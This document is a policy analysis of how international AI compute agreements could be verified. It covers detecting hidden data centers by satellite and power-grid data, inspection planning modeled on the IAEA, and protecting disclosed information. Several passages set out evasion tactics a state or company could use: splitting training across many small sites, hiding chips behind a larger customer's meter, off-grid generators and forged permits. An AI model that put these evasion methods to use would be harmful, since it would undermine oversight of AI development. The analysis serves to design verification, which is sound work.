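Searching for smaller data centers also means checking more possible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, not counting other buildings that could be mistaken for data centers.

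The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a classifier for recognizing data centers. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below that size, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Governments may also be able to find smaller sites than a researcher working from public data can.

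Large sites can also be missed. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. A state trying to hide a site could also put it inside an existing factory or underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but that verifiers could not fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

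If an agreement required advance notice of training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites would make it risky to carry out an undeclared run in one place, because finishing within two years would take 20,000 to 40,000 H100s. Satellites would do almost nothing to enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, since a few dozen chips could exceed it in two years.

### Spreading a training run over many small sites

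A developer could also try to avoid detection by dividing a large training run among many sites that are each too small for satellites to identify. In ordinary training, all the chips work on one version of the model and exchange updates after every batch of data, so developers prefer to keep them in one building. Under a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before exchanging updates with the others. An ordinary internet connection can handle much of this traffic.

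The main constraint is memory. Every site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so small sites can train only small models. The developer can partly make up for this by training a small model on more data, but this takes more compute. Parshall uses a simulator by Robi Rahman to estimate how much compute splitting a run adds, because nobody outside the leading companies knows how well the method works at the largest scale. The results suggest that it adds little unless there are many sites with limited memory and slow connections.

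The draft by Scher and colleagues would help here, because it limits the memory of an unregistered cluster as well as its speed. Under Parshall's assumptions, a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 1,313 sites of 16 H100s if each site has as much memory as it needs, but 33,838 sites if each stays within the draft's memory limit. The limit would be less of an obstacle to a government, which might have the skills to solder memory from other devices onto its AI chips.

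### Looking for hidden sites in the power grid

In a study published in November 2026, Parshall examined whether electricity data could reveal a run like this in the United States. The evader in the study is a private but well-funded group, and the smallest site has 16 H100s, the draft's limit for unregistered clusters.

Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts on average, including their share of the servers. Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling, which brings the site to about 26 kilowatts. An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, so a cluster this size hidden in a house would use as much electricity as about 20 homes, and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year. Parshall concludes that evaders would have to use commercial or industrial buildings.

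A federal survey from 2018 suggests that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most of these buildings use electricity in a different daily pattern from a training site. Offices and shops use much more by day than at night, so their load factor (average use divided by peak use) is typically about 0.5. A training site runs around the clock, so its load factor is close to 1. Its operator could switch the chips off at night to make the site look like an office, but would then need twice as many chips and sites to do the same work.

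Few ordinary buildings have such a flat profile. Parshall looked at buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts and counted those with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. There were 6 among 796 buildings with real meter readings, and about 8 among 492,000 in a computer model of the country's buildings. Inspectors would have about 3,700 ordinary buildings to check if the first rate held nationally and about 8 if the second did, and either number is manageable. But these buildings use about twice as much electricity as a 16-chip site, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the smallest sites.

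Utilities already use power data in similar ways. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers whose power use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site would use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering its lines with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This comparison is less useful against an AI developer who pays the bill, because the meter then records all the electricity the developer uses.

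### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

An evader could hide the chips inside a factory or a large office building and share its electricity meter. Parshall assumes that the host would have to use at least five times as much electricity as the hidden site to avoid attracting attention. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 H100s under that assumption. Power data alone cannot identify which of them contain hidden chips, so inspectors would have to visit some of the possible hosts at random.

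The table shows how many visits a year inspectors would need for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years, assuming the evader can get enough memory and inspectors recognize every hidden site they visit.

| Size of run | Hidden sites of 16 H100s | Visits a year | Hidden sites of 128 H100s | Visits a year | Hidden sites of 2,048 H100s | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
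| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

Small sites can be hidden in more places, but an evader needs more of them and inspectors have to find only one, so a larger training run is easier to catch. The evader would also need more accomplices. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year, and electricians, internet providers and the host's own staff might notice the equipment.

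For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 workplace-safety inspections a year. Most of Parshall's scenarios require fewer. In a harder case, where small sites can hide within much larger hosts, inspectors would need about 40,000 visits a year for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 800 for 10²⁷. If they recognized a hidden site on only half of their visits, they would need roughly twice as many.

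The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the smallest run in the table. Under the same assumptions, two sites of 16 H100s could exceed it within two years. For a 95 percent chance of finding one of the two, inspectors would need to visit about 91,000 of the 235,000 possible hosts each year, three times as many places as the workplace-safety inspectors visit. Power data could thus help a great deal with an advance-notice agreement, but the cap would still be very hard to enforce.

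A 95 percent chance may not be the right goal either. Parshall cites a rule from the mathematics of inspections, under which a rational actor cheats if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a government expected a secret model to benefit it nine times as much as the penalty would hurt it, inspectors would need at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the model to deter the government. Even a 99 percent chance might not deter one that expected a decisive military advantage.

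### What power data would miss

All these numbers come from a single paper about the United States and rely on American data about buildings, meters and workplace inspections. Another country could have far more factories that run all night, or far fewer reliable meters. Parshall says that AI wrote the paper's appendices and most of its footnotes, which contain much of the technical support for its claims.

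More efficient chips will make power data less useful for finding undeclared data centers. A site with the computing speed of 16 H100s would use about 15 kilowatts instead of 26 if it ran on certain newer liquid-cooled Nvidia servers. Many more buildings use that much electricity, and a load that size could go unnoticed within the normal use of many more.

Parshall leaves out off-grid power. A site with its own generators may draw nothing from the grid, and the turbines in Memphis show how quickly a company can install them. Those turbines were visible from the air, but a military base or an industrial plant could have generators for other reasons. Inspectors could also check the electricity production and emissions that some industrial plants report, but only in countries that collect and publish these figures.

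The study's most important assumption is that the meter data can be trusted. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's data center, but in an agreement between the United States and China, the government itself may be hiding one. It could alter the records, leave out a military base or tell a utility to ignore one customer. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters on power lines, or at least surprise access to the utility's equipment, and they would learn a lot about the country's industry and military from the data. They would also have to enter thousands of ordinary businesses. American workplace inspectors already do this under American law, but letting Chinese inspectors do it would be very different.

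For this reason, power monitoring is probably more useful for helping a government enforce an agreement at home than for reassuring its rival. It would still help international inspectors, who could concentrate on the sites that governments control if each government could catch private evaders on its own territory.

### False alarms and forged evidence

Most suspicious buildings will turn out not to be AI data centers. Cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock also draw steady power. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to distinguish because they are also full of computers that run all day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, some of them as large as the biggest AI data centers of recent years.

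Verifiers need an easy way to clear suspected sites before they ask for an inspection. They could look at older satellite images, find the owner in business records or ask the state for an explanation. A flat power profile, unusual cooling and a delivery of servers at the same building would together be much stronger evidence than any one of them alone, but only if the sources were independent, so ten articles that repeat one press release should count as a single source.

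Forgery is a growing problem. The IAEA's workshop report warns that generative AI enables disinformation on an unprecedented scale, including false images, video, audio and text. A rival could forge a contract for a secret data center to trigger an embarrassing inspection, or flood an open-source database with false leads to waste analysts' time. A cheating state could publish false permits that make a data center look like a warehouse.

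A building's whole history is harder to forge than a single document. A building that supposedly took two years to construct should appear in many satellite images from companies in different countries, and analysts can buy those images directly from them. Analysts can also check a permit with the office that issued it. These checks work best for large construction projects. If a forged document describes a few servers in an existing office, earlier satellite images can't confirm or contradict it, so someone has to inspect the office in person.

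### Open countries are easier to assess

Satellites can photograph sites in Nebraska and Inner Mongolia equally well, but documents that help explain the images are much easier to find in Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses regulatory filings as well as images to assess Google's site there. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates a capacity of 123,000 H100-equivalents for a large site in Inner Mongolia, based on images, the cooling model and assumptions about the chips. It names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips, but marks both as speculative.

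Analysts can still learn a good deal about Chinese sites. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI concluded that buildings on another campus in Inner Mongolia were in use after looking for parked cars, water vapor above the cooling towers, and the colored streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images. It learned from a local government announcement that another building was nearly ready. It estimated the campus's computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of that at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data center.

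Most of the sites that Epoch AI has mapped are in the United States. It accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the list, but the list probably omits many sites in China. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider, cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. That count includes planned sites and perhaps many small ones, so it cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's 96.

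In one respect, however, a Chinese site would be easier to see from above, because it would need about twice as much power and cooling as an American site with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that 10 megawatts of computing equipment provides about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 but only about 5,600 at the VNET site, which probably uses less efficient Huawei chips.

Differences in openness between countries can distort an assessment in two ways. An open country produces more permits, local news and complaints, so analysts will find more contradictions there and ask its government more questions, even if it is complying. However, an open country is also easier to clear of suspicion. In a closed country, analysts may find nothing wrong simply because little information is available.

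In an invented example, verifiers initially see a 10 percent chance that each of two countries, one open and one closed, has a secret data center. Their search would find such a site 90 percent of the time in the open country and 50 percent of the time in the closed one. If they search both and find nothing, their estimate should fall to about 1 percent for the open country but only to about 5 percent for the closed one.

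A verification body should therefore publish how likely its methods were to find a hidden site in each country, along with its findings. It could also let closed countries raise that likelihood, for example by showing inspectors construction permits and giving them access to electricity meters. Giving an empty search the same weight in closed and open countries would reward states for publishing less, although some governments would call the distinction unequal treatment. Classified intelligence from other governments could fill some of the gaps, but the two governments best placed to collect it on AI are the United States and China themselves.

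## Using intelligence from other governments and protecting what states disclose

The IAEA has no spies or spy satellites, so it relies on governments for secret intelligence. It classes this as third-party information, which includes anything a state, organization or individual volunteers about another state. Some of it is routine, such as a report that a company turned down a suspicious order for nuclear equipment. Some comes from a government's own spying and suggests that a country is hiding a site.

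### How the IAEA handles a tip

Tips are a tiny share of the information the IAEA reads. In 2014, it was receiving around 700,000 entries in states' accounting reports each year and about 150 reports of refused nuclear purchases. But a tip can point to a place that a state's own reports leave out.

Staff with the relevant technical expertise assess whether a tip is credible and compare it with the state's declarations, inspection results and open sources. If it still raises a question, the IAEA first discusses it with the state concerned, and may then ask for documents or a visit. The agency says that it can resolve the concern in most cases, and that some tips have turned out not to be credible.

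IAEA staff must thoroughly analyze any piece of information before acting on it. A tip from another government can therefore give the agency a reason to investigate, but it should never be the only basis for a finding. Russia has nonetheless complained about the agency's use of such information.

### From the Iranian archive to a finding

The IAEA came under heavy public pressure to act on a tip in 2018. That April, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented documents on Iran's past nuclear weapons work that Israeli agents had taken from a secret archive in Tehran. In September, he told the United Nations General Assembly that Iran also had a "secret atomic warehouse", according to AFP's *IAEA fends off Israel pressure over Iran* (2018), and urged the IAEA to visit it. A US State Department official backed him. But The Jordan Times reported that a US intelligence official called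 his claims "somewhat misleading", because the site held nothing that would help Iran speed up activities banned under its 2015 nuclear deal.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, replied without mentioning Netanyahu. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, he said that the agency did not take any information "at face value" and sent inspectors only when needed, and that its independence was paramount.

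The agency was investigating anyway. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes information from September 2018 about an undeclared location that had allegedly stored nuclear material and equipment, but does not name the source. From early November, commercial satellite images showed scraping and landscaping there, consistent with an attempt to clean up the site. Inspectors took samples in February 2019, and the agency detected particles of processed uranium. It judged Iran's explanations "not technically credible".

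The agency also had questions about three other undeclared locations. In July and August 2019, it sent Iran a letter about each one, with the detailed information behind its questions, according to the IAEA's earlier report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). Iran did not reply to the letters or to three reminders. In January 2020, Iran refused access to two of the locations and wrote that it would not recognize allegations about past activities. In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran*, the Iranian official Kamalvandi (2020) argued that the requests rested on "fake information" from Israeli espionage. Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had added any new tips to substantial information it had held for years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA has 'serious concern' on undeclared nuke material,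 activities in Iran*.

Inspectors finally entered the two locations in August and September 2020, after the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and their samples from both contained processed uranium. In May 2025, the agency concluded that the three locations had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Turquzabad, the site sampled in 2019, stored material or equipment from that program between 2009 and 2018, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran blamed the contamination on sabotage and accused the agency of lacking impartiality.

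Netanyahu had pointed to a real site, but the American intelligence official was also partly right, since the uranium came from an old program. The samples mattered because other governments could accept them as evidence without trusting Israel.

An AI verification body could copy these steps, but it would have to be much faster. Inspectors took their first samples about five months after Netanyahu's speech, and the agency needed another six years to reach its overall conclusion. At today's pace of AI progress, the longest training run worth starting lasts about five months.

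AI inspectors would also have no equivalent of the uranium particles that survived the clean-up. If a state had three months to empty a secret data center, inspectors might find only a building with unusually large power and cooling capacity. They would need access within days of a credible lead, and the government that supplied the lead would have to keep it secret until they arrived.

### Three ways to report an undeclared data center

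Israel was not a neutral source of intelligence about Iran, but the IAEA's staff and Board come from many countries. In a joint US-Chinese secretariat, most tips about one partner would come from the other. Instead of sharing intelligence with the secretariat, the two governments could rely on national technical means (their own satellites, signals intelligence and other sensors). A third possibility is for people and companies to report directly to the verification body.

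| Arrangement | Who can check the source | What a false lead costs | What protects the informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party judges alone | Only the government that collected the intelligence | Retaliation, or the end of the agreement, over a violation that never happened | Secrecy, because the government does not have to show its evidence |
| Parties submit leads to a common body | The body can test the claim, but often not the source | A wasted inspection, which may expose legitimate secrets | Limits on who sees the lead, and removal of identifying details |
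| Whistleblowers and companies report directly | The body can question the person and examine documents | Mostly staff time, if the body checks the story before asking for a visit | Anonymous channels, legal protection and sometimes asylum |

Governments can judge compliance on their own when violations are large and slow. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the example of the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which had no inspections. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could easily see them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military planes and outsiders could not easily tell which they were making.

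A very large data center, like a warship, is hard to hide while it is being built. Once it is running, it is more like an aircraft factory, because outsiders can't easily tell what is happening inside. National technical means might be enough to find large undeclared sites under an agreement that requires advance notice, but they would reveal little about a forbidden training run at a declared site.

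Iraq shows how much harm a mistake can do when a government judges alone. In 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden its programs successfully in the past, so the lack of evidence did not surprise them. In fact, Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996. Panda and McKeon observe that governments find it harder to set aside worst-case scenarios as the stakes rise, and there are many such scenarios for AI.

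A common body could require corroboration. Suppose verifiers initially see a 10 percent chance that a state has a secret data center. The state's rival would report such a site 80 percent of the time if it existed, but also 40 percent of the time if it did not, by mistake or out of malice. A report from the rival should therefore raise the verifiers' estimate only to about 18 percent. If independent power records also point to the site, and would do so 80 percent of the time for a real data center but only 5 percent of the time otherwise, the estimate rises to about 78 percent.

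Governments might keep their best leads from a body that verifies AI agreements, because a state that sees the details of an accusation, as Iran did, may work out who supplied them. Coe and Vaynman cite research finding that a government that reveals evidence of cheating can lose some of its ability to detect cheating later. To reduce this risk, the body could accept only a location and a reason to look there, then collect its own evidence.

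A government could also invent leads to get inspectors into its rival's best laboratory. The body should therefore record how each government's leads turn out, and give less weight to new leads from governments that have often been wrong.

Direct reports from insiders would make the body less dependent on the two rivals. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq kept most of its biological weapons program hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Members of the defector's clan killed him soon after he returned to Iraq in 1996. An engineer who reported a secret government data center might need protection for many years, and their relatives might too. Chinese engineers would probably run greater risks than American ones, so a hotline could produce more leads about the United States even if China were cheating more.

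Companies could report missing chip shipments or suspicious cloud customers, much as nuclear suppliers report orders they refuse. But a company might make a report to hurt a competitor or cover up its own failure to check a buyer, so the verification body should ask for contracts and delivery records.

The United States and China would spy on each other whatever the agreement said. A common body that accepted leads from governments, companies and individuals would let both governments test their suspicions before acting on them.

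### Why a state that complies may still refuse inspections

The body would also hold everything that states had declared to it. Information that shows whether a state is complying also shows what it has and where, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must detect cheating often enough to make it not worthwhile. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. No deal is possible if the transparency requirement demands more monitoring than the security requirement allows.

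Leaving out a discount for future benefits, the transparency requirement is:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here τ is the chance of detecting a secret attempt to arm in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and k is its cost. G is how much better off the state would be after succeeding than after being caught. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance. The state loses this reward if the other side detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become known.

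With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 1 for k, 10 for S and 50 for G, monitoring must detect at least a third of attempts. If G rises to 80, the minimum becomes two-thirds. If the state could safely accept only enough monitoring to detect half of all attempts, an agreement would be possible when G is 50 but not when it is 80. A belief that secret training could bring a decisive lead in AI would have the same effect as raising G.

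In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible without the security problem, however tempting it is to cheat, because the state can open up until cheating is no longer worthwhile. Some of their evidence for the problem comes from Iraq. To confirm that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the office that concealed the weapons programs and guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed inspections of these sites even after it had given up the weapons, and senior American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

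Officials can also exaggerate the danger of revealing secrets to inspectors. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. An AI company that objected to an inspection because of trade secrets might similarly be hiding poor security. Verifiers should ask exactly what sensitive information an inspection would reveal and whether a different procedure would avoid revealing it.

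### What Iran's declarations did not prevent

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. On June 12, 2025, the agency's Board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on June 22. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material.

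Iran's declarations may not have helped the attackers choose targets, because the main enrichment plants had been public knowledge for years and Israeli and American intelligence agencies had studied them closely. But declaring the sites and admitting inspectors did not protect the sites from attack, and Iran then disclosed much less. In July 2025, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A September agreement on resuming inspections lasted only until November. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Later that month, the United States and Israel attacked again.

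As of June 4, 2026, the only declared site inspectors had visited since the February attacks was the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the 2025 attacks began, or about ten significant quantities. A year later, it could not confirm how much was left or where it was. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment facility at Isfahan.

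A register of data centers could also serve as a list of targets, especially if it described their power connections and cooling. Iranian drones have already damaged commercial data centers in the Gulf. A register would add little to what Epoch AI has mapped from public sources about the largest American sites. It would reveal more about small sites, military sites and many Chinese ones, so China might give up more secrecy than the United States by making an identical declaration.

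In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that Iran was bombed even though almost nobody doubted the agency's main conclusions. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspections could not easily determine. The Board had found that Iran had failed to cooperate and that the agency could not rule out diversion, but governments decided for themselves how dangerous this was.

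An AI verification body could likewise be sure that 40,000 chips were missing without knowing what they had been used to train. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, which would leave little time for diplomacy. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond, for example by increasing inspections or suspending market access. A government that feared a rival's decisive AI lead might still attack, but it would have other steps to try first.

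### How better analysis can make agreement harder

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to data centers, where the same chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the military. To check whether a training run stayed below a threshold, a verifier might ask how many chips a data center has, how they are linked and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country could redirect its computing in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

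Better analysis would help verifiers detect violations, but it would also help them infer things they were never meant to know. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. It could also store the records and analyze them years later with much better AI, so a state has to consider future methods of analysis as well as current ones.

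Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A state that fears spying will share less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The test-ban talks had a similar problem. A nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a ban emphasized the conditions under which hiding a test this way would work best, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to do.

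Daley does not measure how strong this loop would be. Better analysis could also weaken it, because states could disclose less if verifiers could reach the same confidence from less detailed data. Daley proposes joint tests of what each monitoring method detects and what it leaks, ideally before governments settle on their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

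### Ways to disclose less

Negotiators can start by not requiring states to disclose information that verifiers do not need. An advance-notice agreement with a high threshold could work without recording the purpose of every chip or the location of every small cluster. The cap that Scher and colleagues propose needs a much fuller register, so it would expose more information.

A state could also submit its register in encrypted form, along with a digital fingerprint of each entry that would reveal any later change. Inspectors would choose entries at random, and the state would decrypt only those. As in a physical count, inspectors would need to check only a few hundred entries to detect a large shortfall. They would still need some way to confirm the total, and if they found a discrepancy, the state would have to decrypt more entries.

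The IAEA protects the information it collects mainly through confidentiality rules. Staff can see safeguards information only if their work requires it. The safeguards department keeps its computer network separate from the rest of the agency's, logs all activity on its systems and stores classified papers in safes inside secure offices. Employees sign a confidentiality undertaking that still binds them after they leave.

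Coe and Vaynman note that an outside monitor could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security by revealing only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to report violations honestly and to keep spies out. The inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out. A joint US-Chinese secretariat would find it especially difficult to earn this trust because its staff would have close ties to the two governments. One precaution would be to keep each country's most sensitive records on its own territory, in a jointly guarded room where inspectors could read but not copy them.

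Automated checks could reduce the need to trust inspectors. For the INF Treaty, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The closest equivalent for computing is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP while keeping the code and training data secret.

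*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) says that such a method should nearly always accept a true claim from an honest developer and have only a small chance of accepting a false claim from a dishonest one. Checking the claim should also take much less work than the original computation. The paper cites a result that limits such shortcuts when a computation relies on answers from an outside system, even without a privacy requirement.

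The verifier also needs to know that the data in the proof came from the real chips. Many proposals rely on a secure processor that records what the chips do, but each government may suspect the other of tampering with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence from the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method supplies raw evidence of how the chips were used, so verifiers would still need other methods to check whether that use was allowed.

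Even yes-or-no answers reveal information if verifiers ask often enough. Weekly answers from 100 data centers would give a rival 5,200 data points a year, and the timing of each "no" could be informative. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work for a whole agreement against a determined government.

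## Deciding where to inspect

A verification body would have more sites to inspect than inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of between two and three per facility. AI inspectors would probably be harder to hire, because the IAEA and the OPCW pay their inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

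Inspectors could start visiting data centers now, without any new technology. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also describes a proposed four-level scheme for auditing AI, whose top level combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample chips. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

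### From fixed criteria to a plan for each state

The Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA's rulebook from the 1980s, set how often inspectors visit each type of facility and how much they check on each visit. Both depend on the type and amount of nuclear material. The rulebook uses three detection probabilities (20, 50 and 90 percent) and assigns higher ones to material that a weapon could use directly. It assumes that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so two identical plants get the same inspections regardless of their countries' other capabilities.

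Fixed criteria make equal treatment easy to check, because anyone who knows the criteria can count the visits. But they concentrate inspections on declared facilities and give a state a good idea of what inspectors will do next.

A state-level approach starts from the paths a state could take to a weapon, which inspectors must be able to detect. Under the current procedure, described in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts estimate how long the state would need to complete each path, using standard processing times for a model secret facility. A path is near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if two to five, and long term if five or more. Short paths and those that involve sensitive material or processes get higher detection goals.

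Analysts then set a target for each step so that together the steps meet the goal for the path. For example, if the goal were a 75 percent chance of detection, inspectors could meet it with an independent 50 percent chance at each of two steps. The team responsible for the state chooses among the measures that the state's agreement permits, and decides how often and how thoroughly to use them. An annual plan lists these activities, and the agency can change it during the year if new information arrives.

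The team can often choose from several measures. By the end of 2013, the IAEA had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities, and it could make unannounced inspections at 50. Some operators also submit "mailbox" declarations, time-stamped records that they cannot take back and that inspectors later check at random. Data center operators could similarly submit each day's chip logs before knowing whether inspectors were coming, so they could not rewrite the logs to match what the inspectors found.

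By mid-2025, the agency had applied the new procedure to 45 states. The number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. So far, the procedure has mostly redirected inspectors within each state.

Budget figures from 2014 suggest larger savings. The 53 states that then had tailor-made approaches held 75 percent of safeguarded nuclear material but accounted for only about half of the safeguards budget. Another 55 states, which had comprehensive agreements but no additional protocols, held 2 percent of the material and accounted for more than 20 percent of the budget. However, inspecting even a small stock has fixed costs, so tailoring saves less than this comparison suggests.

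For AI, the time classes would have to be measured in days or months, and an annual plan would go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues propose that states update their chip registers at least every 90 days, and inspectors could revise their plans on the same schedule.

### Six factors and their AI counterparts

The IAEA uses six state-specific factors to adjust its effort in a state. The table gives an AI counterpart for each factor and separates what verifiers could count from what they would have to judge.

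| IAEA factor | AI counterpart | What verifiers could count | What they would have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn | The limits the state has accepted and the latest conclusion about its compliance | Obligations in force | Whether the chip register is complete |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Computing and chip industries | Chips held, domestic chip production, power capacity | How well developers could train a model across many small sites |
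| Technical capabilities of the national system of nuclear accounting | National chip register | Audits carried out, chips with serial numbers, unexplained gaps | How independent the auditors are |
| The agency's ability to use certain measures in the state | Monitoring methods that work there | Sites that allow cameras, network limits or surprise visits | Very little, since a method is either usable or not |
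| Nature and scope of cooperation with the agency | Cooperation with the verification body | Late reports, refused visas, hours inspectors wait for entry | Whether answers are frank and complete |
| The agency's experience in the state | Results of earlier inspections | Unresolved anomalies, equipment failures | Whether the failures were accidents |

The IAEA describes all six as objective and excludes political considerations, though some member states have worried about how much discretion the factors leave. Its examples of cooperation include many things that are easy to record, such as whether reports arrive on time, but also how a state responds to questions. Two analysts could disagree about whether the same reply was evasive.

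Cooperation could mislead AI verifiers in another way. A government with a secret data center might cooperate fully at its declared ones to get fewer visits. A good record should therefore mean fewer routine counts at declared sites but have little effect on the search for hidden ones.

Inspectors need to be similarly cautious about the quality of the national register. The IAEA can save effort by sharing inspections with a competent national authority or using its data. AI inspectors could do the same, but they would still need their own measurements, because the government that keeps the records may be cheating.

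### Two states with the same number of chips

An invented example shows how much the factors can change an inspection plan. Two states each declare 500,000 H100s in 20 data centers and add 200,000 a year. One makes its own chips and keeps poor records, so its production figures have a standard error of 10 percent. The other imports every chip, and exporters confirm each shipment by serial number, so its import figures have a standard error of 0.2 percent. Under an agreement that requires advance notice of large training runs, verifiers want to know whether either state keeps 40,000 new chips off its register.

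Suppose fixed criteria require four visits a year to every data center of this size, at ten inspector-days per visit. Each state gets 80 visits, which take 800 inspector-days, and no inspectors visit the factories. Only the chip balance is likely to reveal the missing chips. If each yearly inventory is accurate to within 0.5 percent and no chips leave the register, a two-sigma alarm has about a 49 percent chance of detecting the missing chips in the producing state and an over 99 percent chance in the importing state.

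In a tailored plan, cameras and seals replace some of the visits to data centers. Inspectors count the chips at each site once a year and make ten random surprise visits, which takes 300 inspector-days per state. In the producing state, one inspector is also at the factory gate every day, and others make 45 three-day visits to warehouses and suspected hidden sites. Inspectors make 20 such visits in the importing state, because shipment tracking would not reveal smuggled chips.

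| | Producing state | Importing state |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria: inspector-days a year | 800 | 800 |
| Fixed criteria: chance of detecting 40,000 missing new chips | 49% | Over 99% |
| Tailored plan: inspector-days a year | 800 | 360 |
| Tailored plan: chance of detecting 40,000 missing new chips | Over 99% | Over 99% |

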